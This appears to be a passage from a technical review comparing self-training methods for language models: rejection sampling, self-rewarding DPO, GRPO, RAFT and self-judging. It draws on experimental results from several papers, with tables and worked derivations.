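The model repeated each stage five times, and a solution had to pass every time. The first solution that passed became the training example for that question. In a simpler version, the model just judged whether each solution was correct, also five times.

Training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions raised its average score on two mathematics competitions by about 2.4 points. With the simple check the gain was 4.9 points, and with the three-stage check it was 8.4, so filtering added about 2.5 and 6.0 points respectively. The 16.7-point gain in the paper's abstract is the sum of the three-stage check's gains on the two competitions.

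Lee and Liang also tested the models on a separate group of benchmarks, which they used to choose which saved version of each model to keep. The table gives average gains in points over the original Qwen3-4B for both groups.

| Subject | Final tests, no filter | Final tests, three-stage check | Selection benchmarks, no filter | Selection benchmarks, three-stage check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.4 | +8.4 | +3.8 | +5.0 |
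| Science | +3.3 | +5.6 | +3.9 | +4.4 |
| Programming | −1.6 | +4.2 | −1.9 | +5.8 |

The evidence for filtering is strongest in programming, where it turned a loss into a gain on both groups of benchmarks. In mathematics, the filter added 6.0 points on the final tests but only 1.2 on the selection benchmarks. The larger figure depends heavily on AIME 2026, where repeating each stage one or three times gave a gain of 1.7 points and repeating it five times gave 10.0. Because the gain jumped so sharply at one setting, it may be partly luck.

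Stricter checking can also reduce the gains from training. When the model wrote only one solution per question, five repetitions of each stage gave an average gain of 1.5 points in mathematics, less than with no filter. Lee and Liang suggest that the check left too few examples.

Keeping every accepted solution instead of one per question reduced the mathematics gain from 8.4 points to 4.9. This is probably because easy questions were overrepresented, a bias that also affects rejection sampling.

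The filter takes a lot of compute, but the model no longer needs it after training. Lee and Liang also applied the three-stage check to test answers without training the model on its outputs. This took up to 168 model calls per problem and gave Qwen3-4B an average gain of 7.4 points in mathematics. The trained model gained more with a single call per problem.

### The conflict over unfiltered data

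Training on unfiltered solutions raised programming scores for Zhang and colleagues but lowered them for Lee and Liang. Both teams used Qwen models with 4 billion parameters and tested them on LiveCodeBench problems from slightly different date ranges. In the table, the "Instruct" and "Thinking" models are from Zhang and colleagues, and the plain Qwen3-4B is from Lee and Liang.

| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B |
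|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Truncation | top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | top-p 0.95 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
| Training examples, counting repeats | 80,000 | 9,600 | Up to 256,000 |
| Change on version 5 | +11.4 | +3.5 | −2.1 |
| Change on version 6 | +7.5 | +3.3 | −1.1 |

No experiment has isolated the cause, so what follows is inference. The most obvious candidate is a low sampling temperature, which may reduce the benefit but doesn't seem enough to make a model worse. Below a temperature of 1, the coefficient $1-T$ in the training loss is positive, so training narrows the model's choices at forks instead of evening them out. But Zhang and colleagues also sampled Llama at 0.8, and it still improved, though only slightly on version 5. Lee and Liang's unfiltered solutions, also sampled at 0.8, raised scores in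 mathematics and science.

Truncation is a weaker explanation, since the Thinking model improved with the same top-p setting as Lee and Liang's model. The starting model could matter more. The three models are different releases with different earlier training, and their version 5 scores before self-training ranged from 34.3% to 59.6%.

Lee and Liang also used a learning rate four times as high as the Thinking model's, and their model may have processed more than 25 times as many examples. They had only 9,168 programming questions, compared with 53,125 in mathematics, so their model probably trained on each programming solution more often. Repeatedly imitating wrong programs could have caused the loss, but repetition alone can't have, because the filtered programming data went through the same training recipe and raised the scores.

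This explanation would reconcile the two results. Light training on high-temperature samples may mostly lower the probability of unlikely tokens, so errors in the programs matter little. Heavier training may teach the model the programs, including their mistakes, which makes the filter's precision much more important. Training the same model with each recipe on the same unfiltered samples would test this.

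## What learning from rejected answers adds

Rejection sampling trains only on the accepted answers, while DPO also learns from the rejected ones. To measure what the rejected answers add, researchers need to keep the prompts, samples and judge the same and change only the training update. No published comparison does this exactly, but several come close.

### The positives-only test

Yuan and colleagues tried self-rewarding without rejected answers. They took 11,254 answers that the model had rated 5 out of 5, added them to the human-written answers and trained with SFT. GPT-4 compared the resulting model with one trained on the human-written answers alone. The new model won 29% of the comparisons and lost 30%. Changing the balance between the two kinds of data didn't help, nor did any other configuration they tried.

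Against the same baseline, a round of ordinary self-rewarding with DPO won 49.2% of comparisons and lost 14.5%, using only 3,964 preference pairs. The model scored its own answers in both cases, so the type of update seems to matter a great deal.

However, DPO differed in more than its use of rejected answers. Keeping only answers with perfect scores favours prompts that the model already handles well, whereas DPO used the best and worst answers to each prompt, whatever their scores. Answers on AlpacaEval also became about 42% longer after the round of DPO, and these comparisons did not correct for length.

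### Four methods from one starting model

The fullest comparison comes from the *Temporal Self-Rewarding* experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues first trained the model with SFT on 5,000 answers and 1,871 judging examples, then ran four rounds of each method from that starting point. One method was a variant of SPIN in which the model judges its own answers and uses the worst as the rejected one.

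The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the evaluator. The starting model scored 8.73%.

| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling (SFT) | Model's best | None | 9.04 | 9.58 | 8.82 | 6.63 |
| SPIN | Reference | Model's own | 5.63 | 7.09 | 4.97 | 8.93 |
| SPIN with judged rejections | Reference | Model's worst | 7.37 | 7.82 | 5.83 | 9.82 |
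| Self-rewarding | Model's best | Model's worst | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |

At its best round, rejection sampling had gained 0.85 points (from 8.73 to 9.58), while self-rewarding had gained 11.19 (from 8.73 to 19.92). Filtering and imitation alone therefore achieved about 8% of self-rewarding's gain (0.85/11.19).

Both versions of SPIN also use rejected answers, and one has the self-judge pick them, but neither gained much more than a point. Rejected answers alone therefore don't explain the other 92%. Self-rewarding differs from the self-judged version of SPIN only in taking its chosen answer from the model instead of the dataset.

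One possible explanation is that a model can lower the SPIN loss by learning the style of the reference answers. When the model writes both answers, their style is similar, so differences that affect the judge's score stand out more. But the reference answers may also have been worse than the model's best ones.

### How far to trust the 8%

The same experiments give different shares on other measures. This table again uses each method's best round.

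| Measure | Start | Rejection sampling | Self-rewarding | Share of gain from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 8.73 | 9.58 | 19.92 | 8% |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 5.96 | 7.33 | 19.69 | 10% |
| Arena-Hard | 6.3 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 10% |
| MT-Bench | 4.81 | 5.08 | 5.74 | 29% |

On Arena-Hard, the margin of error is about one point, so the 0.3-point gain from rejection sampling could be zero. The comparison depends even more on which round is chosen. Imitation had achieved about half of self-rewarding's gain on MT-Bench after one round, but after four rounds the model scored lower than it had at the start on every measure in the table.

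The training settings may have put imitation at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues list three epochs at a learning rate of 0.000002 for SFT and one epoch at 0.0000005 for DPO. If the SFT settings also applied to the rejection-sampling rounds, those runs made three times as many passes over the data at four times the learning rate, which could have caused overfitting and the decline in later rounds.

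Rejection sampling and SPIN were tested on only one base model. The researchers were also promoting a rival to self-rewarding, so they had little reason to tune any of these baselines carefully. The 8% is best read as a sign that imitation contributed little in this particular set-up.

### Preference pairs with an answer key

Imitation does much better on problems with checkable answers. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison on Llama-2-70B-Chat. The model wrote 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and the researchers used an answer key to sort them into correct and wrong. They added the dataset's solution to the correct group, then paired correct solutions with wrong ones to make 55,000 to 60,000 preference pairs.

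They compared SFT on the chosen solutions, plain DPO on the pairs, and a loss that combines the two:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

The second term is the SFT loss on the chosen solution, divided by the solution's length $|y_w|$. This term has weight $\alpha = 1$. Unlike DPO, it directly rewards making the chosen solution more likely. The table gives accuracy on three datasets after one round.

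| Training update | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Plain DPO did worse than imitation on both mathematics datasets, even though it trained on the same chosen solutions plus the wrong ones. The combined loss did best on all three datasets, but it beat imitation on MATH by less than a point.

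Pang and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and wrong solutions during training on GSM8K. SFT on correct solutions made the wrong ones more likely too, by nearly as much. Plain DPO widened the gap but made correct solutions less likely. The combined loss made correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely.

Imitation on twice as many examples did not make up for leaving out the rejected solutions. It reached 66.9% on GSM8K, well below the 73.1% that the combined loss achieved with the original data.

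### Imitation against GRPO

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is now a common way to train models on problems with checkable answers. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. If one answer in a group of four is correct, its $A_i$ is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. If all four are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero, and the prompt has no effect on training.

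In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with RAFT, which here means training only on correct answers. They used a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems and sampled four answers per problem from the current model in every iteration. Their improved version, RAFT++, corrects for samples from a slightly outdated model and limits the size of each update. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

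| Method | Uses wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Using wrong answers doesn't guarantee an improvement. RAFT++ finished only 0.2 points behind GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 behind on Llama. Reinforce, a plain policy gradient method with rewards of 1 and −1, did worse than RAFT++ on both models. Iterative DPO, tested only on Qwen, also did worse than RAFT++.

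Xiong and colleagues added parts of GRPO to Reinforce on the Llama model to find out where GRPO's advantage comes from. Dropping prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong improved training reward the most. Dropping prompts whose answers were all correct had little effect, as did dividing by the standard deviation. They concluded that GRPO benefits mainly from ignoring prompts without a correct answer, as RAFT also does.

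One of their results doesn't fit this conclusion well. Subtracting the group's average reward also stops every group in which all answers are wrong from affecting training, but this change alone didn't raise the training reward. Dropping those prompts also changes the make-up of each training batch, so ignoring them may not be the whole explanation.

Learning from wrong answers seemed to help later in training. RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, at first improved faster than GRPO, which also trains on wrong ones. But RAFT++ slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. By then, RAFT++ had lost much of its entropy (how widely a model spreads its probability), so it was exploring fewer solutions.

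### A larger gap with less data

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, found a much larger advantage for GRPO. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of at most 100 synthetic problems. Each problem requires applying several operations to a range of integers to get a final number, such as a count or a median.

For rejection sampling, the base model generated 192 solutions per problem, and a new copy trained on the correct ones. GRPO drew fresh samples from the current model at each of 300 steps. On the easy and mixed-difficulty sets, each method used 19,200 samples in total. Chaudhry tuned rejection sampling with 27 runs but used a single existing recipe for GRPO. The base model scored 67.3% on the test problems.

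| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 that the base model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The last row uses only the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. Chaudhry predicted before training that limiting rejection sampling to these problems would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower with these problems than with the full mixed set. This isn't strong evidence against the explanation from Xiong and colleagues, because imitation already learns nothing from problems without a correct answer.

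Three rounds of rejection sampling, with new samples from the latest model each time, reached 70.1%, closing 3.2 points (about 30%) of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO. The remaining 7.7 points can't all be attributed to learning from wrong answers, because GRPO also compared answers within each group, refreshed its samples far more often, used a higher learning rate and drew more samples on this set.

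The mix of problems may also account for some of the gap. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions used for imitation. GRPO sampled the same number of answers each time it drew a problem, and most of its improvement was on hard test questions. With the mixed set, it raised accuracy on those from 29% to 58%. Limiting the number of correct solutions per problem might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry didn't test this.

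The two papers are therefore compatible. Imitation comes close to GRPO when it trains on fresh samples from many problems, but falls well behind when it reuses one batch of samples from a few problems. Self-rewarding loops also train on a fixed batch sampled once per round, so in that respect they are closer to Chaudhry's experiment.

### Rewarding right answers or penalizing wrong ones

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separately tested the two parts of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the family of methods that includes GRPO. One version only made correct answers more likely, while the other, which never trained on a correct answer, only made wrong answers less likely. The table gives results on the MATH test set for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

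| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 95.5 |
| Both, with correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 87.1 | 96.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO, without reducing pass@256. Training on correct answers alone raised pass@1 by 10.9 points but made the model worse than before training when it had four or more attempts per problem. On two smaller competition tests, the correct-only version had slightly higher pass@1 than the wrong-only version but again did worse with many attempts.

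Penalising a wrong answer shifts a model towards the alternatives that were already most likely. Suppose four tokens could come next, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each token, called a logit. If it samples the first token and the answer turns out to be wrong, training pushes that token's logit down by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. It pushes each other token's logit up by 0.5 times that token's probability, which gives 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025.

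If the answer is correct, all four signs reverse. The sampled token gains and every alternative loses, including any that would have led to another correct solution. Over many updates, this concentrates probability on a few solutions.

Penalizing wrong answers works only if the likely alternatives are good, so it depends heavily on what the model already knows. Zhu and colleagues used Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics, and they recommend their weighted method for such models. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that correct answers reduce entropy and wrong ones help preserve it, but reports that training on either kind alone damaged reasoning over time.

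The type of wrong answer may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses provide a much stronger training signal than random mistakes. It trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

### What happens to pass@k

Training on wrong answers may do more to preserve a range of solutions than to raise pass@1. Researchers disagree about how much of that range a model must lose. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. Zhu and colleagues' model, trained only on wrong answers, showed no such drop on MATH, scoring 96.9% at 256 attempts both before and after training, but gains on some problems could easily hide small losses on others.

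*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes falling pass@256 to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Ordinary training made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but losses on others increasingly cancelled out these gains. When the model was trained only on problems it had failed in all eight initial attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Diversity can therefore depend on which problems are used for training, as well as on whether the model learns from correct or wrong answers.

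Chaudhry's GRPO models also became more reliable without solving a wider range of problems. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%, a difference within the margin of error. Learning from rejected answers can preserve coverage better than imitation does, but there is less evidence that it extends coverage.

### Why chat may depend more on rejected answers

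The next table shows the percentage of the full method's gain that imitation achieved in each experiment. The full method differs between experiments, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Gain from imitation | Gain with rejected answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, chat | 0.85 | 11.19 | 8% |
| Chaudhry, counting, 73 problems and three rounds | 2.8 | 10.5 | 27% |
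| Pang and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | 2.0 | 7.0 | 29% |
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | 9.6 | 17.5 | 55% |
| Pang and colleagues, MATH | 4.3 | 5.2 | 83% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama, RAFT++ | 14.5 | 15.3 | 95% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen, RAFT++ | 32.5 | 32.7 | 99% |

Chat has the lowest share, but the share varies so widely among checkable tasks that the type of task can't be the only explanation. The reasons given below for why the type of task might matter are conjecture.

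Filtering with an answer key already gives a perfect training target, so rejected answers can't improve the target, although they may help the model get closer to it. In chat, a judge often rates one acceptable reply only slightly above another, so filtering improves the answers only a little.

For example, suppose a model writes two kinds of reply, A and B, equally often, and the judge prefers A to B 60% of the time. If the developer samples two replies to each prompt and keeps the preferred one, 55% of the kept replies are A. A model that imitated the kept replies perfectly would write A 55% of the time, up from 50%. Sampling more replies per prompt would raise that share somewhat further.

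DPO can amplify the same preference. Its loss is lowest when the odds of A against B have grown by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, this is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which would raise A from 50% to about 98%. Real training stops well short of this but shifts probability in the same direction. The same effect would amplify a judge's slight preference for long or confident replies, so a larger gain in win rate may not reflect an equal gain in answer quality.

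If this account is right, imitation should work better in chat when the filter is more selective. The original RAFT experiments fit that prediction. A separate reward model chose the best of 32 replies for the chat model to imitate, and people preferred the resulting model to one trained with PPO. The ARC-Challenge result also fits. Lucky guesses on its multiple-choice questions pass the filter, and imitation contributed less there than on either mathematics dataset.

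Even in mathematics, solutions with bad reasoning can pass a check of the final answer. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had Claude examine solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in about 26% of those with the correct final answer. Training a model to imitate all of these correct-answer solutions would reinforce the flawed reasoning along with the good.

DPO may also do less damage in chat than in mathematics. Correct and wrong solutions to a problem often share many steps, so training against the wrong solution can also make valid steps less likely. That could be why plain DPO lowered the probability of correct solutions on GSM8K. In chat, if both replies in a pair become less likely, the probability may move to a third reply that is just as acceptable.

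Most of these comparisons change both the judge and the task, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Imitation can work even when a model judges its own answers, since Lee and Liang improved a model's mathematics by training it to imitate solutions that passed its own checks. But their three-stage check was much stricter than a score out of 5, and they didn't compare SFT with DPO on the same solutions.

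## What the model's own judgment adds

In self-rewarding training, the model being trained produces its own labels, so they contain no information it doesn't already have. Its judgment can still help if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. How much it adds depends on the size of that advantage and on whether another source of labels would have worked as well.

### The generation-verification gap

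Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this advantage an exact definition. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers that model $f$ writes, which on a mathematics test is its accuracy. A judge $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a rule $w$ turns the score into a weight, such as 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Reweighting the model's answers produces a new distribution $f_g$, and the generation-verification gap is the resulting change in quality:

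$$f_g(y\mid x)\;\propto\; f(y\mid x)\,w\big(\hat u_g(x,y)\big),\qquad \text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f).$$

In self-judging, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and as a judge it accepts 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 24 wrong ones. The accepted answers are therefore 57% correct, 17 points higher than the full set. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the accepted answers would be no more accurate than the full set, however few it accepted.

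A model that is already 99% accurate can't have a gap of more than one point. Song and colleagues therefore also divide each question's gap by the room left for improvement. In the example, this relative gap is 17 out of 60, or about 28%.

The gap measures selection before any training. If the model learns to reproduce the selected answers well, it should improve by about the size of the gap. But a gain after self-training can overstate how good the model's judgment is, because the model can also improve for unrelated reasons. After one round of self-training on GSM8K, Qwen-1.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by more than their gaps because they had learned to put answers in the format the test required.

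### Which models and tasks have a gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap on base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, which had no training as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked every answer once. They tried several kinds of check:

- the probability that the model gives to the label "Correct"
- written reasoning that ends in a verdict or a score from 1 to 10
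- a knockout tournament in which the model compares answers two at a time

On grade-school and competition mathematics, the weakest models, including Llama-2 7B, had gaps of zero or less with nearly every check, even though they solved some of the problems. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining computation, but the absolute gap did not. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation.

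They also had models judge one another. For a given writer, a stronger judge widened the gap. The gap narrowed when the same judge assessed a stronger writer, because that writer's mistakes were harder to spot. When a model judges its own output, the judge and the writer improve together, so the two effects oppose each other.

The gap was nearly zero on trivia, and only the largest models had a gap on sudoku. The table shows accuracy and gap in percentage points for three Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions and on 288 4×4 sudoku puzzles.

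| | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, accuracy | 13.87 | 29.09 | 41.45 |
| Trivia, gap | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Sudoku, accuracy | 0.62 | 2.09 | 8.82 |
| Sudoku, gap | 0.04 | −0.07 | 16.99 |

Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so a model gains little by judging its own answers. A finished sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, yet the smaller models couldn't even check one. Song and colleagues suspect that these models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked sudokus.

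Later work complicates the trivia result. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, so for a while there was a large gap between the two abilities.

The two results are compatible. A model that can confirm an answer but almost never writes it has no correct samples to select, so its ability to check answers can't help self-training. The wrong answers in the two tests also came from different sources. Song and colleagues had each model check its own mistakes, which it presumably found plausible, whereas Davidson and colleagues mainly supplied the candidate answers themselves.

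Davidson and colleagues treat aesthetic judgment, such as recognising good prose, as a separate kind of gap with no objective measure. Judging chat replies probably falls partly into this category, so the gap is harder to measure in the setting Yuan and colleagues designed self-rewarding for.

### Sharpening: how selection can help without new information

Self-training can't create information that isn't already in the model, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it can make existing information easier to reach. A model can easily compute the probability of an answer it is given, but finding its most probable answer may require searching an enormous number of possibilities.

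Taking the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, two continuations are equally likely, and after B, only one is possible. The three complete answers then have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Choosing token by token leads to A and one of the 30% answers, and misses the 40% answer that starts with B.

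Sharpening performs this search during training, so the model later gives the preferred answer directly. Huang and colleagues define sharpening for any self-reward, meaning any score the model computes for its own answers. They study two algorithms and prove their theorems for the simplest self-reward, the log-probability of the whole answer.

One way to use the model's own judgment is best-of-$N$ imitation, which uses SFT to train the model on whichever of its $N$ answers it scores highest. This is RAFT with the self-reward in place of a reward model's score.

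The other is closer to DPO. It raises the average self-reward $r(y)$ while penalising departures from the starting model $p_{\text{base}}$. The ideal result is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\;=\;p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

when $r$ is the log-probability. With $\beta=0.5$, the 40% answer in the example rises to 54%, and with $\beta=0.1$ it rises to 92%. To approximate this, the algorithm samples two answers $y$ and $y'$ and minimises

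$$\Big(\beta\,[\,s(y)-s(y')\,]-[\,r(y)-r(y')\,]\Big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. Ordinary DPO uses only which answer scored higher. This loss also uses the size of the difference.

### When each algorithm is enough

Everything depends on how often the model already writes its best answer $y^*$, meaning the one with the highest self-reward. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

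$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p_{\text{base}}(y^*\mid x)}\right].$$

$C$ is 2.5 if the best answer has a probability of 40% on every prompt, and 1,000 if that probability is one in a thousand. In the worst case, any algorithm that only samples answers from the starting model and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to $C$. Best-of-$N$ imitation comes close to this limit, so imitation is enough when coverage is good.

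The preference-style algorithm also depends on coverage. If the best answer is at least $1+\gamma$ times as probable as any other, the number of samples needed for the guarantee grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so near-ties need many samples. Best-of-$N$ imitation avoids this problem because it picks the higher-scoring answer as soon as both appear in the same batch, however small the difference.

The preference-style algorithm has an advantage when coverage is poor. If it keeps sampling from the updated model and includes a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers, the number of samples it needs no longer depends on $C$, and for some simple classes of model it needs exponentially fewer. Self-rewarding samples new answers each round but has no such bonus, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

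These theorems concern answers that the model rates highly, which aren't necessarily correct. Huang and colleagues tested whether such answers are more often correct by selecting the most probable of 50 sampled answers on several models and tasks. This was more accurate than a single random sample in every case, but not always more accurate than greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Short answers tend to have higher probabilities, so on GSM8K the method selected GPT-3.5 answers with too little reasoning.

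Training a model to imitate the selected answers also improved accuracy, but unevenly. Compared with token-by-token decoding from the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a training run, so it somewhat overstates the gain. Huang and colleagues never prompted a model to grade its answers, so their results support the general mechanism more than self-rewarding's particular way of judging answers.

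### Replacing the judge

The most direct test of the self-judge is to replace it with another model. In the *Temporal Self-Rewarding* experiments, Wang and colleagues reran all four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, using Auto-J, an existing judge model, to score the answers. They tried Auto-J with 6 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives each judge's best round on each measure.

| Judge | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
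|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no self-training | 8.73 | 5.96 | 6.3 | 4.81 |
| The model itself (8B) | 19.92 | 19.69 | 9.4 | 5.74 |
| Auto-J 6B | 20.95 | 22.36 | 10.2 | 5.54 |
| Auto-J 13B | 21.43 | 28.94 | 13.8 | 5.62 |

Auto-J, the 6B judge, did about as well as the self-judge. The loop apparently needs a reasonably good judge, but that judge doesn't have to be the model in training. Auto-J stayed the same throughout, while the self-judge changed every round. The self-judge still didn't pull ahead in later rounds, as it should have if learning to answer had made it a much better judge.

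The 13B judge was clearly better than the self-judge on raw win rate and Arena-Hard, but it led by only 1.5 points on the length-controlled measure and was slightly behind on MT-Bench. Its raw win-rate lead mostly disappeared after length correction, which suggests that it favoured longer answers, so it is hard to say how much better its judgment was.

Wang and colleagues also trained the self-judge on judgments from an outside model, GPT-4o, keeping those that agreed with the dataset's own rankings. GPT-4o also graded the final benchmarks, so part of the effect attributed to the model's own judgment in the table may come from the model having learned GPT-4o's preferences before the first round.

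### Where the judge's accuracy came from

Yuan and colleagues measured how well their model's judgments agreed with people's on held-out Open Assistant conversations. Pairwise accuracy is how often the model's scores put two replies to the same prompt in the same order as the human ranking. Rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Rank correlation (Spearman) |
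|---|---|---|
| SFT without judging examples | 65.1% | 0.253 |
| With judging examples | 78.7% | 0.279 |
| After round 1 | 80.4% | 0.331 |
| After round 2 | 81.7% | 0.349 |

Pairwise accuracy rose by 16.6 points in total. About four fifths of that gain (13.6 points) came from judging examples that Yuan and colleagues selected using human rankings, and the other 3.0 points came from self-training.

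Rank correlation shows nearly the opposite pattern, rising by 0.026 with the judging examples and by 0.070 during self-training. The two measures may differ because of ties. Without judging examples, the model gave most answers a 4. If a tie counts as a mistake, spreading out the scores would raise pairwise accuracy even if the model's ability to judge quality hardly changed. People wrote these replies, so the figures don't show how well the model ranks its own answers, which are probably more alike.

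The model's judgment also depends partly on how the prompt is worded. With the same model and no judging examples, a different five-point prompt reduced pairwise accuracy from 65.1% to 26.6%.

Yuan and colleagues also ran the whole loop without the judging examples. The model didn't always give a score in the required format, and it gave many 4s, which produced ties that the method discards. The two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment. The model still improved on the SFT baseline in both rounds, but by much less. This run had both a worse judge and far less data, so we can't tell from it how much the judge's accuracy mattered. A fairer comparison would train on 541 pairs from the better judge.

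### Votes, scores and confidence

A model can also grade its answers without a judging prompt. On problems with a short final answer, the simplest method is a majority vote, in which the model solves a problem many times and every solution that ends in the most common answer gets a reward of 1. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, choosing by majority vote generally improved accuracy more than choosing the most probable solution.

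*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared votes with model-written scores on MATH-500, 500 problems from MATH. On both models tested, the votes matched the answer key much more closely than the scores did. The scores were especially poor on the smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. The next table gives accuracy after training with different labels. The DPO runs lasted three rounds, and the run with the answer key used the combined loss of Pang and colleagues.

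| Labels | Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| Model's own scores | DPO | 32.7 | 71.6 |
| Answer key | DPO with SFT term | 42.5 | 72.8 |
| Majority vote | Reinforcement learning | 49.8 | 75.4 |
| Answer key | Reinforcement learning | 49.7 | 74.8 |

Llama lost 14.9 points when it trained on its own scores. Poor judgment can't explain the whole loss, because Llama also lost 5.1 points when it trained with a perfect answer key and a similar method. The remaining difference isn't purely due to the judge either, because the self-scored run used questions the model had written, while the answer-key run used the MATH training set.

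The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because they use the same questions and algorithm, with only the labels changed. Majority vote did as well as the answer key on both models. On MATH-500, Llama improved by only about two points and Qwen by about one. On TabMWP, a set of word problems with tables, Llama rose from 46.4% to 72.4% with votes and 69.9% with the answer key, which is stronger evidence that votes can work.

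Majority vote only works when answers are short enough to match exactly. It can't choose between two essays, so chat still needs a judge of some kind. It can also reward a model for always giving the same wrong answer. Fang and colleagues had to prevent this form of collapse by removing questions on which the model's answers disagreed too much.

### Why wrong votes can still train well

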